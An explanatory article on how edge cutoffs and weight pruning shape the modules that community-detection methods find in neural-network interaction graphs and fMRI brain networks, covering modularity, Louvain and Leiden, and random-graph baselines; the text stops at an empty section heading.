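# Pruning thresholds and the modules found in neural networks

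## How a cutoff turns a neural network into modules

A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by numerical connections, called weights, which training adjusts until the program does its task. A large language model has billions of weights, none chosen by hand, so its builders do not know in detail how it produces an output. Interpretability is the study of how trained networks work. Some researchers in the field hope that a trained network is made up of modules, which are groups of parts that interact strongly with each other and weakly with everything else. They could then study a module on its own, describe what it does, and switch it off to see what the model can no longer do.

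The tools for finding modules come largely from network science and brain research. A researcher represents the neural network as an interaction graph, in which the nodes are parts of the model and each edge has a weight measuring how strongly two parts interact or vary together. Often almost every pair of nodes is connected, but most of the edges are weak. The researcher therefore usually chooses a cutoff, a rule for which edges to keep, and drops the rest before looking for modules. That choice can change how many modules appear, how large they are and which parts belong to them. A reported module may therefore reflect both the model and the cutoff, and separating their effects requires following the procedure step by step.

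### From a trained model to a list of modules

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, applied all the steps to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The nodes are the model's 144 attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another. Heads communicate through a shared vector that each reads from and adds to. For every pair of an earlier and a later head, Wang measured how well the directions the earlier head writes in align with the directions the later head reads from. The measure runs from 0 to 1 and is calculated from the model's weights alone. A later head has three kinds of input (queries, keys and values), so each pair gets three candidate edges, for a total of 28,512.

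To apply the cutoff, Wang compared each edge with the median edge of the same kind between heads the same number of layers apart, and kept the edges that stood out enough that at most about 5% of those kept should be false positives. This left 1,051 edges, or 3.7%. Wang then linked two heads if any of the three edges between them survived, and weighted the link from one to three by the number that survived. The resulting graph no longer includes the measured strengths. Many studies go further and binarise the graph, setting every surviving edge to 1.

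Community detection then searches for a good partition, which assigns every node to one module. Wang's algorithm divided the 133 heads in the main connected part of the graph into five modules of 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19 heads. The module of 30 contained all five of the model's main induction heads, which let the model copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. Wang then ablated this module by freezing the output of each head at its average value. GPT-2 normally predicts a string of random tokens far better the second time it appears, and ablating the module removed 94.7% of that advantage. Ablating random sets of 30 heads, spread over the same layers, removed a median of 1.9%.

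This is good evidence that the module contains the components that do the copying, but weaker evidence for its exact boundary. Besides the five induction heads and one head that feeds them, the module has 24 members. Freezing only those 24 caused a 13.5% drop, while freezing one of the random control sets of the same size caused a 36.1% drop. The 24 do matter in combination, since freezing them together with the feeding head caused a 72.9% drop. But a group with a somewhat different boundary might have passed the same test.

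Other cutoffs would have given Wang's algorithm quite different graphs. Some 47% of the candidate edges are clearly stronger than they would be between heads with randomly oriented weights, and keeping all of these would have left about 13,400 edges. Replacing the median-based measure of spread with the ordinary standard deviation removes 61% of the 1,051 edges, leaving about 410. Wang rejected the first rule because it keeps nearly half of all possible edges, and the second because strong edges inflate, by up to five times, the standard deviation used to judge them. These reasons are sensible, but they don't establish how much the five modules would change under a different rule.

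### Cutting edges and pruning weights

Wang's cutoff removed 96% of the edges without changing GPT-2's predictions, because the edges existed only in the graph. Weight pruning, unlike pruning the graph, changes the model itself. An engineer sets small weights to zero, often to make the model smaller or faster. This changes the model's outputs and may make it worse at its task, so engineers often train it further to recover the lost performance.

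Trimming the graph and pruning the weights are easy to confuse when a researcher takes neurons as nodes and the model's own weights as edges, because deleting every weight below 0.01 gives the same graph whether or not anyone runs the pruned network afterwards. If the researcher only trims the graph, its modules describe how the original model's strong connections are arranged. Modules found after weight pruning describe the pruned model, and they apply to the original only to the extent that the two models work alike.

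In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) apply their cutoffs to a graph of neurons, not to the model itself. They link neurons of the language model Llama-3.1-8B that repeatedly matter for the same predictions, and drop a link if it rests on fewer than five shared prompts or does not exceed chance by a wide margin. They change the model only afterwards, when they test a module by setting the activity of chosen neurons to zero and observing the predictions. This is not weight pruning, because the change lasts for one test and they choose neurons by module, regardless of the size of their weights.

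### Absolute and density cutoffs

Bordier, Nicolini and Bifone (2017), in *Graph Analysis and Modularity of Brain Functional Connectivity Networks*, explain that weak edges are usually dropped because experimental noise affects them most and because a sparser graph is easier to handle, both theoretically and computationally. They add that weak edges may carry real information about structure.

An absolute cutoff keeps every edge whose weight exceeds a fixed value. A density cutoff keeps the strongest edges, whatever their weights, up to a fixed share of all possible edges. That share is the graph's density. A graph of N nodes can have at most N(N − 1)/2 edges, so one with E edges has density 2E / (N(N − 1)). Some researchers instead fix the average number of edges per node, which is equivalent to fixing the density when the graphs they compare have the same number of nodes.

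A graph of eight nodes shows how the two cutoffs behave. The nodes form two halves, each made of two pairs, and every node is connected to every other. The four edges within pairs weigh 0.9, the eight between pairs in the same half weigh 0.5, and the sixteen between halves weigh 0.2. An absolute cutoff of 0.3 keeps the twelve edges inside the halves. A second graph has the same pattern at half the strength, so its edges weigh 0.45, 0.25 and 0.1. The same cutoff keeps only the four edges within its pairs, so the two graphs look differently organised although they differ only in scale.

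A density cutoff of 43%, which keeps twelve of the 28 edges, treats both graphs alike. Its weakness is that it would also keep twelve edges from a graph in which all 28 were noise. It can also split a tie. At a density of 25%, it keeps seven edges, which are the four at 0.9 and an arbitrary three of the eight at 0.5.

Brain researchers have used both rules for years. *Combining network topology and information theory to construct representative brain networks* covers densities of 5, 10, 20 and 40% and absolute cutoffs of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and reports no gold standard for either kind. In *Resolving Structure in Human Brain Organization*, Lohse, Bassett and colleagues (2013) object to using a single hard cutoff. It treats a weight just below the line as significantly different from one just above it, and binarising then erases the differences among the edges that passed.

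### The modularity score and its null model

To choose among partitions, an algorithm needs a score. It cannot simply count the edges between modules and prefer the partition with the fewest, because putting all nodes into one module leaves none. Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, explains the way out: a good partition has fewer edges between its modules than one would expect by chance. The modularity score, Q, is the share of edge weight inside modules minus the share expected there:

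Q = (1 / 2W) × Σ (A_ij − γ × s_i s_j / 2W)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of nodes i and j that share a module. A_ij is the weight of the edge between them, s_i is the strength of node i (the total weight of its edges), and W is the total edge weight of the graph. The term s_i s_j / 2W is the expected weight between i and j if every node kept its strength but the edges were placed at random. The resolution parameter γ equals 1 in the ordinary score. A higher γ gives the expected weight more influence, which penalises large modules, so the best partition has more and smaller ones.

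In the eight-node graph the total weight is 10.8, and every node has the same strength, 2.7. Edges within the two halves carry 7.6 of that weight, a share of 0.704. The share expected by chance within each half is the square of its share of total strength, or 0.25, which makes 0.5 for both halves and gives Q = 0.704 − 0.5 = 0.204. Edges within the four pairs carry 3.6, a share of 0.333, against an expected 0.25, so Q = 0.083. At γ = 1, Q for the uncut graph is therefore higher when it is divided into halves than into pairs.

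The random arrangement behind the expected term is a null model, a randomised graph or network that shows how much structure to expect by chance. Researchers choose which null model to use. In *Statistical Mechanics of Community Detection*, Reichardt and Bornholdt use γ to set the weight of the expected edges relative to the actual ones. They also work with a null model in which every edge is equally likely, regardless of the nodes it joins.

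Null models are also useful after an algorithm has found its best partition. A search for modules finds a partition even in random data, and the best partition of a random graph usually has a Q above zero, often far above zero if the graph is sparse. A researcher therefore has to compare the Q of a real graph with the best Q of randomised graphs. Wang's comparison with randomly oriented heads is a null model for single edges, and an edge can pass such a test without belonging to any module.

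### How Louvain and Leiden search

Finding the partition with the highest Q takes too much computation for large graphs, so researchers use algorithms that find a good one quickly. Wang used the Louvain algorithm, introduced in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks* (Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues, 2008). It starts with every node in its own module. It then moves each node in turn into the neighbouring module that raises Q the most, or leaves it in place if no move raises Q. When no single move improves Q, the algorithm merges each module into one large node, adds up the edges between them, and repeats the process on the smaller graph. It stops when Q no longer rises. The result depends on the order in which the algorithm visits the nodes, so two runs on the same graph can produce different partitions.

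Louvain can also produce modules whose parts are not connected to each other, a defect that Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018) described in *From Louvain to Leiden*. This can happen when a node is the only link between two parts of its module and the algorithm moves it to another module. Once the parts left behind have merged into a single node, the algorithm cannot separate them. In experiments by Traag and colleagues, up to 16% of the modules were disconnected and up to 25% were badly connected. Before each merger, their Leiden algorithm adds a step that rebuilds every module from single nodes and may split it. They prove that every module it returns is connected.

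Leiden improves the search, but it can only search the graph left after the cutoff. If the cutoff has removed all the edges between two groups, both algorithms will keep those groups apart.

### What the cutoff does to the eight nodes

Three cutoffs, each followed by binarising, give three different results for the same eight nodes. The table compares the Q of three partitions at γ = 1.

| Graph | Edges | Density | One module | Two halves | Four pairs |
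|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff 0.1, binarised | 28 | 100% | 0 | −0.071 | −0.107 |
| Cutoff 0.3, binarised | 12 | 43% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.083 |
| Cutoff 0.7, binarised | 4 | 14% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Uncut, with weights | 28 | 100% | 0 | 0.204 | 0.083 |

At a cutoff of 0.1, every edge survives and becomes a 1, so the graph is complete and the best partition is a single module with Q = 0. This cutoff removes no edges, so binarising alone has hidden the halves. At 0.3, the graph splits into two separate blocks and the best partition is the halves, with Q = 0.5. At 0.7, only the strongest edges remain and the best partition is the pairs, with Q = 0.75.

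Raising γ on the uncut graph produces the same sequence of partitions as raising the cutoff, from one module to halves to pairs. The best partition is one module while γ is below about 0.59, the halves up to about 1.48, the pairs up to about 2.67, and eight single nodes beyond that. A researcher who leaves γ at 1 and sets a cutoff of 0.7 has therefore in effect chosen small modules, even though neither setting specifies module size.

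The likeness is even closer for the Constant Potts Model, another score that Leiden can optimise. This score adds up the edge weight inside each module and subtracts γ for every pair of nodes there, with no comparison to a random arrangement. Traag and colleagues describe its γ as "a sort of threshold", because the density inside a module has to reach it. In the eight-node graph, the best partition under this score changes at γ = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, which are the three edge weights. Setting γ to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 gives one module, the halves and the pairs respectively, the same results as the cutoffs but without removing any edges. The match will be less exact in less regular graphs, because the score depends on the average edge weight in a group, while a cutoff applies to each edge separately.

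Unlike a choice of γ, a cutoff cannot be undone later by changing another parameter. In the graph binarised at 0.1, the best partition changes from one module directly to eight single nodes at a γ of about 1.14, and no value of γ makes the halves the unique best partition. After a cutoff of 0.3, the halves remain the best partition until γ reaches 2.67, when the graph splits into single nodes without passing through the pairs. After a cutoff of 0.7, the pairs remain the best partition up to γ = 8, and the halves are never the best. Varying γ is standard advice because, as *Community detection in networks* (2016) points out, one rarely knows the size of the modules in advance, and partitions that persist over a range of γ are good candidates. In a graph that has already been cut, however, this persistence may come from the cutoff.

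The rise of Q from 0 to 0.5 to 0.75 doesn't show growing modularity either, because the underlying network is the same in all three graphs. Once a cutoff has removed every edge between k equally strong modules, all the remaining weight lies inside them and Q is 1 − 1/k, however strong the removed edges were. Q is therefore 0.5 for two such modules and 0.75 for four. The partition into pairs has a Q of −0.107, 0.083 or 0.75, depending only on the cutoff. This means that Q values from graphs of different density are not comparable. Q also depends on graph size. According to *Community Structure in Graphs* (2007), the larger of two graphs with the same type of modular structure has the higher Q.

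The reason, given in Newman's account, is that the expected term depends on the strength of each node, and deleting edges changes those strengths. He was discussing a method that repeatedly splits a network in two, and warned that deleting the edges between the parts would make the next split maximise "the wrong quantity". *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, which defined modularity, avoids this problem by computing Q on the full network even after its algorithm has removed edges. The same precaution works after a cutoff. When Q is computed on the uncut weighted graph, the pairs that scored 0.75 score only 0.083, which is lower than the score for the halves.

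### Comparing the partitions themselves

If Q cannot show whether two cutoffs agree, one can compare the partitions directly. The usual measure is the adjusted Rand index. It takes every pair of nodes and asks whether the two partitions treat it alike, by putting its members together in both or apart in both. The plain Rand index is the share of pairs on which they agree. The adjusted index subtracts the agreement expected by chance and rescales the rest, so that identical partitions score 1 and unrelated ones 0 on average. It can also fall below 0. Warrens and van der Hoef (2019), in *Understanding partition comparison indices based on counting object pairs*, give it as

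AR = 2(NT − PQ) / (N(P + Q) − 2PQ)

Here N is the number of node pairs, P and Q are the numbers of pairs that the first and second partitions put in the same module, and T is the number that both do. (This Q is not the modularity score.) Comparing the two halves with the four pairs gives N = 28, P = 12, Q = 4 and T = 4. The partitions agree on 20 of the 28 node pairs, a plain Rand index of 0.71, but the adjusted index is only 0.36. They still do not contradict each other, because every small module lies wholly inside a large one. A low index between two cutoffs can therefore mean that the nodes regrouped into different modules, or only that one cutoff divides the same modules more finely. Warrens and van der Hoef also show that large modules dominate the index, so small ones can change completely without affecting it much.

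Wang reports an average index of 0.84 between one Louvain run and nine others, with a minimum of 0.67. The runs used different random seeds but the same cutoff, so these figures measure how much Louvain's results vary on a fixed graph, not the effect of changing the cutoff.

A cutoff may change the groups less in real graphs than in the eight-node graph. In *Weight Thresholding on Complex Networks*, Yan, Jeub and colleagues (2018) removed weak edges step by step from structural brain networks, a world trade network, an airline network and a co-authorship network. The groups stayed largely the same even after most of the edges had gone. Their test made stability easier to find because they kept the weights of the surviving edges instead of binarising, and scored the best match between many partitions of the full graph and several of the cut one. They attribute the stability to a correlation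 common in real networks, where heavy edges tend to attach to nodes with many edges. When they destroyed that correlation, the groups were no longer stable. The eight-node graph lacks the correlation because every node has the same number of edges and the same strength. A researcher would have to measure whether a trained model's interaction graph has it.

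## Human brain networks: what changes when weak links are dropped

Brain researchers have spent years testing what a cutoff does to a graph. Most of their graphs come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood oxygen as a stand-in for brain activity. A volunteer typically lies in the scanner for several minutes with no task while the machine records an image of the brain every second or two. The researcher divides the brain into regions and averages the signal within each one to get one series of values per region. The correlation between two regions' series, from −1 to 1, becomes the weight of the edge between them. A high correlation means that the regions tended to be active at the same time, but it doesn't show that nerve fibres join them.

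The details of this recipe vary a great deal. *Graph theory approaches to functional network organization in brain disorders* (Hallquist and Hillary, 2018) reviewed 106 clinical studies and found graphs of 10 to 67,632 nodes, with at least 50 ways of dividing up the brain. About 40% of the studies binarised their graphs, 45% kept the weights and 12% did both. More than half did not make clear how they handled negative correlations.

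### Why researchers drop weak links

A short scan gives only a rough estimate of each correlation. If two regions were unrelated, their correlation measured from 180 independent images would still have a standard deviation of about 0.07. The real error is larger because each fMRI image resembles the one before it. Among thousands of pairs, many weak correlations will therefore be due to chance. *The role of spatial processing in verbal serial order working memory* keeps the strongest 11.47% of edges. It gives the removal of chance correlations as a reason for dropping the rest, and adds that binarising may make modules easier to detect.

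The amount of computation matters for the largest graphs. A graph of 90 regions has 4,005 pairs, but one of 67,632 nodes has about 2.3 billion. Computation is a weaker reason for dropping weak links in *Investigating functional brain networks in multiple sclerosis patients*, which cites it for graphs of 116 regions, or 6,670 pairs.

Some measures also need a sparse graph. Characteristic path length is the average number of steps on the shortest route between two nodes. Global efficiency is the average, over all pairs of nodes, of the inverse of the shortest route's length, so shorter routes give a higher value. The clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of a node's neighbours that are connected to each other. In a binary graph with every edge present, all three equal 1 in every brain. The modularity score can use edge weights, so it doesn't need a sparse graph. In *Longitudinal monitoring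 of the mouse brain reveals heterogenous network trajectories during aging*, Özalay, Mediavilla and colleagues (2024) accordingly searched for modules using all positive correlations, and applied density cutoffs of 10 to 25% only when computing summary measures.

Another argument for dropping weak links is that nerve fibres connect each region to only some of the others, so a graph that links every pair of regions looks unrealistic. But two regions' activity can be correlated through intermediate regions, so a dense graph may describe correlated activity quite well.

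### From 30% to 1.8%

Zhang, Telesford and colleagues (2016), in *Choosing Wavelet Methods, Filters, and Lengths for Functional Brain Network Construction*, compared people with schizophrenia and healthy people using graphs of 90 brain regions. They kept the strongest 30% of edges, about 27 per region, because earlier studies had found small-world organisation (dense local clusters joined by short routes) at that density. That precedent doesn't show that 30% is a suitable threshold for finding modules.

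In *Brain Network Modularity Predicts Exercise-Related Executive Function Gains in Older Adults*, Baniqued, Gallen and colleagues (2018) used densities of 2 to 10% and took their main results from 6%, which leaves about 15 edges for each of 252 regions. In *Associations between genetic risk, functional brain network organization and neuroticism*, Servaas, Geerligs and colleagues (2016) started from the same published list of regions. They computed most of their measures at every density from 1 to 30%, but looked for modules only at 1.8%, which a selection method had identified as optimal. That density left fewer than five edges per region, and the algorithm returned six modules.

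Recent studies have not settled on one threshold. *Functional network reorganization after magnetic resonance-guided focused ultrasound thalamotomy* identifies its main modules at a density of 15%, while the paper on multiple sclerosis covers densities from 5 to 80%. *Locating the epileptogenic zone for drug-resistant epilepsy through neuroelectrophysiological brain network topology* still uses an absolute cutoff, keeping only correlations above 0.7 in electrical recordings, on the grounds that weak ones often come from currents spreading through tissue.

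*Functional Network Organization Underlying Individual Differences in False Feedback Susceptibility* uses densities of 10, 15, 20 and 25%, with 15% as the main one. The stated purpose of the lower limit is to avoid disconnected nodes. But one of its networks has only nine regions, and therefore 36 possible edges. Connecting nine nodes takes at least eight edges, and a 15% density keeps about five. Only the 25% density could connect the whole network. A range of densities that works for a whole-brain graph can therefore fail for a small one.

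### Absolute cutoffs and unequal densities

If a person's correlations are lower overall, their network keeps fewer edges under an absolute cutoff, as happened with the half-strength copy of the eight-node graph. This matters because most network measures depend on density. In a random graph, for instance, the chance that two neighbours of a node are linked equals the density, so adding edges at random raises the clustering coefficient while the graph stays just as random.

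van Wijk, Stam and Daffertshofer (2010), in *Comparing Brain Networks of Different Size and Connectivity Density Using Graph Theory*, examined this problem with artificial networks. They generated random graphs, regular lattices and small-world graphs, 200 times for each setting, and varied the number of nodes and the average number of edges per node. The rule that generated each type stayed the same, so a measure of its organisation should have stayed the same as well. Path length nevertheless changed with both quantities, and by different amounts in different types of network. A researcher could correct for the effect only by knowing the type in advance, which is usually what the research is meant to discover.

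Recordings from 20 people who gripped a sensor in six different ways show the same difficulty. Clustering and path length differed clearly between the conditions, but the average number of edges also differed, and the two measures changed with it. The data therefore can't show how much of the difference came from the task. Readers of clinical papers often can't check for this problem, since only 29 of the 106 studies that Hallquist and Hillary reviewed clearly described the average number of edges per node.

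A common remedy is to divide each measure by its value in random graphs with the same numbers of nodes and edges. In simulations by van Wijk and colleagues, this sometimes made the problem worse. Clustering in a random graph depends on size and density, but clustering in a lattice does not, so dividing the lattice value by the random one introduces a dependence. The small-world index, which divides normalised clustering by normalised path length, is especially sensitive. For one set of anatomical brain data, the index was 7.84 with 998 regions and 1.84 after they were merged into 66. Size alone did not fully explain the gap in their simulations, but the two versions fitted different small-world models, so there was no agreed baseline for a correction.

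Fixing the average number of edges removes the difference in density but creates another problem, which van Wijk and colleagues also described. A weakly connected network can reach that number only by including correlations that are not significant, while a strongly connected one must leave out some significant correlations. They concluded that none of the methods they examined was fully unbiased.

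### Results that reverse as the cutoff moves

In *The (in)stability of functional brain network measures across thresholds*, Garrison, Scheinost and colleagues (2015) examined how the choice of cutoff affects a study's conclusions. They scanned 50 men and 50 women eight times each and built graphs of 278 brain regions. They binarised the graphs at every absolute cutoff from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and at every density from 1 to 99%. At each cutoff they compared men with women, and 20 younger adults with 20 older ones. They ran these analyses with and without global signal regression, an optional step that removes the average signal of the whole brain.

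With that step, path length was greater in women at absolute cutoffs from 0.24 to 0.57, and greater in men from 0.73 to 0.75 and from 0.82 to 0.88. Published studies had used cutoffs from 0.1 to 0.8, so two teams could have reported opposite findings from the same data while both using cutoffs within that range. The shape of the curve suggests an explanation. Path length rises as edges disappear, because routes become longer, and falls once the graph breaks up, because the calculation leaves out pairs with no route between them. A group with lower correlations would reach the peak at a lower cutoff, so its path length would be greater than the other group's at low cutoffs and smaller at high ones.

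Results also reversed in single regions. Without global signal regression, the sex difference in clustering changed direction in 76 of the 278 regions under absolute cutoffs, but in only three under density cutoffs. For the participation coefficient, which measures how widely a region's edges spread over different modules, the counts were 68 and 24. Garrison and colleagues tested each region at each cutoff at the 0.05 level, so some of these reversals are probably due to chance. But chance would affect both kinds of cutoff, and the gap between them is large. Nearly all the reversals under density cutoffs occurred at extreme cutoff values.

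The modularity score, Q, was among the steadier measures. Younger adults had a higher Q than older ones under both kinds of cutoff, with and without global signal regression. The sex difference was less robust, and under absolute cutoffs either sex could have the higher Q. Q rose as the density fell and ended in a sharp peak, as expected from the arithmetic of the eight-node graph. Garrison and colleagues did not compare which nodes belonged to each module.

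Density cutoffs are not always more stable than absolute cutoffs. In one comparison using the same preprocessing, global efficiency was higher in men under absolute cutoffs and higher in women under density cutoffs. Both results held over a range of cutoffs, so we can't use stability to decide which one to believe.

### How a difference in strength becomes a difference in structure

A density cutoff kept the same edges in the eight-node graph and its half-strength copy because every weight in the copy was half the original. In a real recording, the noise doesn't shrink with the signal. Suppose noise shifts every edge weight up or down by as much as 0.1. In the original graph, edges inside the halves still weigh at least 0.4 and edges between them at most 0.3, so a density of 43% keeps the twelve edges inside the halves. In the copy, an edge inside a half can fall to 0.15 while an edge between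 the halves rises to 0.2. Because the cutoff still keeps twelve edges, it may wrongly keep an edge between the halves and drop one inside a half.

A single swap of this kind joins two separate blocks. Global efficiency rises from 0.43 to about 0.65, average clustering falls from 1 to about 0.8, and the Q of the two halves falls from 0.5 to 0.41. Someone comparing the binary graphs would call the second more random and less modular, although the underlying networks have the same pattern and differ only in strength.

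van den Heuvel, de Lange and colleagues (2017), in *Proportional thresholding in resting-state fMRI functional connectivity networks*, tested whether this happens in comparisons of patients with healthy controls. For each person they took the average of all positive correlations as a measure of overall connectivity. They then cut each graph to a fixed density, binarised it, and measured efficiency and clustering. The table gives their results for patients relative to controls, at a density of 15% for fMRI and 25% for the electrical recordings (EEG). The last column shows how overall connectivity correlated with efficiency across all the people in each dataset.

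| Dataset | Patients / controls | Overall connectivity | Global efficiency | Clustering | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia, fMRI | 48 / 44 | 4.8% lower | higher (p = 0.028) | lower (p = 0.052) | −0.87 |
| Autism, fMRI | 42 / 37 | lower (p = 0.007) | higher (p = 0.018) | lower (p = 0.009) | −0.93 |
| ADHD, fMRI | 190 / 330 | 1% higher (p = 0.30) | lower (p = 0.058) | higher (p = 0.029) | −0.90 |
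| Autism, EEG | 12 / 19 | lower (p = 0.018) | no clear difference (p = 0.19) | no clear difference (p = 0.18) | −0.60 |

The difference suggesting that patients with schizophrenia have more randomly organised brains disappeared when van den Heuvel and colleagues removed the four patients with the lowest overall connectivity and the four controls with the highest (p = 0.43 for efficiency). The smaller sample does not explain this, because the difference remained when they removed people at random. Leaving out the most severely ill patients does not explain it either, because removing seven controls and no patients had the same effect.

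They also compared successive groups of 20 patients and 20 controls, starting with the least connected patients and the most connected controls. As the groups' overall connectivity converged, so did their efficiency. In later comparisons, where the patients had higher connectivity than the controls, they had lower efficiency, so the choice of people reversed the supposed effect of the disease.

The pattern also appears in healthy people. Among 466 volunteers, the 100 with the lowest overall connectivity had higher efficiency and lower clustering than the 100 with the highest. When van den Heuvel and colleagues split each person's scan in half, the half with lower connectivity also gave the more random-looking graph. This counts against the idea that people with low connectivity simply have differently organised brains, though a person's state can also change during a scan.

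Van den Heuvel and colleagues have weaker direct evidence for the role of noise. If graphs from people with weaker overall connectivity contain more accidental edges, the weakest edges in those graphs should be ones that few other people share. They were, but the correlation was only 0.16. The mechanism also depends on which correlations are low. If one graph has weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 and another has 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, a 50% density keeps the same two edges in both. A difference in overall strength causes problems only if it affects the edges near the cutoff, and the team confirmed that it did in their data.

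This mechanism may explain why the sex difference in efficiency reversed with the type of cutoff in the data of Garrison and colleagues. If women had somewhat lower correlations overall than men, an absolute cutoff would make their graphs sparser and so less efficient, while a density cutoff would add more accidental edges and so make their graphs more efficient.

Researchers can adjust for overall connectivity statistically. When van den Heuvel and colleagues did so by regression, the schizophrenia difference was no longer significant (p = 0.82 for efficiency), but a difference in clustering remained for ADHD (p = 0.035). They also compared the observed differences with those between shuffled groups that had the same gap in overall connectivity, and again only the ADHD clustering difference remained. However, if a disease both lowers connectivity and reorganises the network, regression may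 remove the real reorganisation along with the artifact. Both methods also leave the accidental edges in the graph, where they can still affect a search for modules.

*Altered functional connectivity of the hippocampus in cortico-subcortical networks*, a recent paper on psychosis, still applies density cutoffs, on the grounds that equal numbers of edges prevent overall connectivity from creating differences between patients and controls. The results of van den Heuvel and colleagues contradict this for binary graphs. The psychosis graphs keep their weights, which should weaken the artifact but may not eliminate it. A comparison of two language models, or of one model before and after further training, would carry the same risk if their interaction graphs differed in overall strength and both contained noise.

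Hallquist and Hillary raise a more basic objection to equal densities. A disease may change the number of connections in the brain, and a density cutoff removes that difference before anyone has measured it.

### Removing the strongest links first

If weak edges were mostly noise, a graph made only of them should have no sensible modules. Sarkar, Chawla and Weng (2014), in *Resilience of human brain functional coactivation networks under thresholding*, built such graphs. They used data from 1,641 earlier experiments in which people performed tasks in a scanner. The edge weight between any two of the 638 regions reflects how consistently the experiments that reported activity in one region also reported it in the other. The weights are not correlations over time in one person's scan. They run from 0 to 0.3355, and most are below 0.1.

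On the full graph, the Louvain algorithm found five modules with a Q of 0.474. They matched the four reported in an earlier analysis, with one split in two. Sarkar and colleagues then reran the algorithm after removing every edge heavier than 0.2, then 0.1, then progressively lower weights. An ordinary cutoff removes the weakest edges instead. The main modules were still there when no edge heavier than 0.05 remained. At 0.04 the graph separated into two pieces, and at 0.03 the algorithm returned more than 300 modules.

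Sarkar and colleagues compare the sudden change to a phase transition. But at a cutoff of 0.03 the graph had broken into 313 disconnected pieces, which Louvain keeps separate, so the 300 modules reflect this fragmentation rather than a finer division of the brain. The "resilience" in the title is also a property of the graph, because the study removed links only from the graph, not from a brain.

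The persistence down to 0.05 is the more informative result because it means the weak edges follow much the same modular pattern as the strong ones, so dropping them discards information about the modules. But Sarkar and colleagues judged the persistence mainly from maps of the modules, without an index of agreement such as the adjusted Rand index. Their result may also apply less to individual scans. Pooling 1,641 experiments averages out a lot of noise, so a weak edge in their graph is probably more trustworthy than a weak correlation from one six-minute scan.

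### Whether to cut at all

The best argument for dropping weak links is that false edges do more damage than missing ones. Van den Heuvel and colleagues cite earlier work in which, for measures of network structure, excluding false edges mattered at least twice as much as including all the true ones. A single false edge between two modules can change every route between them, whereas a dense module barely changes when it loses one internal edge. By this reasoning, a strict cutoff is worth the lost information, at least for short and noisy scans.

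However, a link's strength is an imperfect guide to whether it is real. Servaas and colleagues set the correlation to zero for any two regions less than 20 millimetres apart, because neighbouring regions can share a signal unrelated to brain activity. This removed 540 pairs regardless of strength, including the strongest ones, which a cutoff on weight would have kept.

*The thresholding problem and variability in the EEG graph network parameters* reports that data-driven methods for selecting edges can give significantly different results from an ordinary density cutoff, even at the corresponding density. A difference between groups could appear or disappear depending on the cutoff. The participation coefficient was the most affected of the measures tested, which raises doubts about claims about modules, because that coefficient depends directly on where the boundaries between modules lie.

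Some recent papers derive the cutoff from the data. *Relapse in alcohol dependence is characterized by disrupted modular brain network organization* removes weak edges up to the percolation point, beyond which the 246 regions would no longer all be connected. *Multiscale EEG network alterations in adolescents with depressive symptoms* adapts the cutoff to the distribution of each person's data, because a fixed value leaves too few edges when brain activity is poorly synchronised and too many when it is highly synchronised. These rules make the cutoff less arbitrary, but they can also produce a different network density for each person, which causes the problem that van Wijk and colleagues described.

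Keeping every edge and its weight avoids having to choose a cutoff, but it does not remove the underlying problem. When van den Heuvel and colleagues repeated their analysis on weighted graphs with no edges removed, overall connectivity still affected the differences between groups, though less severely. The accidental edges remain in such a graph, with small weights instead of weights of 1.

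## Networks whose true modules are known

No one knows a brain's true modules, so a scan alone can't show whether a cutoff revealed modules or produced them. Artificial networks allow a direct test because whoever builds one decides which modules it has. The simplest test uses a network with no modules.

### High scores without modules

Suppose that every pair of nodes in a 100-node network is joined by an edge of random weight. A density cutoff of 5% keeps the 248 heaviest edges. Because the weights are random, every pair of nodes is equally likely to stay connected, so the result is a random graph. It has no modules, but the best partition of such a sparse graph still has a high modularity score, Q.

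Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, traced this to the number of possible partitions. A partition chosen in advance will have about as many edges inside its modules as expected by chance. But a graph has so many partitions that a few have far more, and a search for high Q finds those. In their example, 200 nodes are connected at random with a density of 2%. Such a graph typically has a partition into seven modules with about 36 edges inside each, compared with about 8 for a random division. Together, the seven modules contain nearly two-thirds of all the edges, which gives a Q of about 0.49.

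Reichardt and Bornholdt, in *When are networks truly modular?*, derived an estimate for any random graph. They showed that finding the best partition is equivalent to finding the lowest-energy state of a spin glass, a model of a disordered magnet, and they used known results from physics to get

Q ≈ 0.97 × √((1 − p) / (pN))

Here N is the number of nodes and p is the density, so pN is roughly the average number of edges per node. For 100 nodes, the estimated Q is 0.10 at a density of 50%, 0.19 at 20%, 0.29 at 10% and 0.42 at 5%. Tightening the cutoff on pure noise so that density falls from 50% to 5% therefore makes Q about four times as large. For the example with 200 nodes, the formula gives 0.48, close to the value calculated from the number of edges.

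Sparse random graphs also split into many more modules than dense ones, which have only a handful. In the sparse graphs, nodes on average even have more edges inside their own module than outside it, which meets one of the stricter definitions of a module.

McDiarmid and Skerman (2018), in *Modularity of Erdős-Rényi random graphs*, later proved the main pattern for very large graphs. The best Q approaches 1 if nodes have at most one edge each on average, and 0 if that average grows without limit. In between, it stays within constant factors of 1/√(pN). This confirmed the form of Reichardt and Bornholdt's estimate and ruled out the faster decline that Guimerà and colleagues had predicted. The proven limits are loose, however. Rybarczyk and Sulkowska (2025), in *New bounds on the modularity of G(n, p)*, lowered the constant in the upper limit to below 3. At 100 edges per node, a constant of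 3 allows a Q of up to 0.3, three times the estimate. At five edges per node, the limit is above 1, so it excludes nothing. Most cutoffs leave a graph so sparse that generating random graphs and measuring their Q is more useful than the theorem.

These baselines are high enough to matter for the brain studies. By this estimate, a random graph with as many nodes as Baniqued and colleagues had brain regions would have a Q of about 0.18 at their highest density and 0.43 at their lowest.

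### Choosing the comparison

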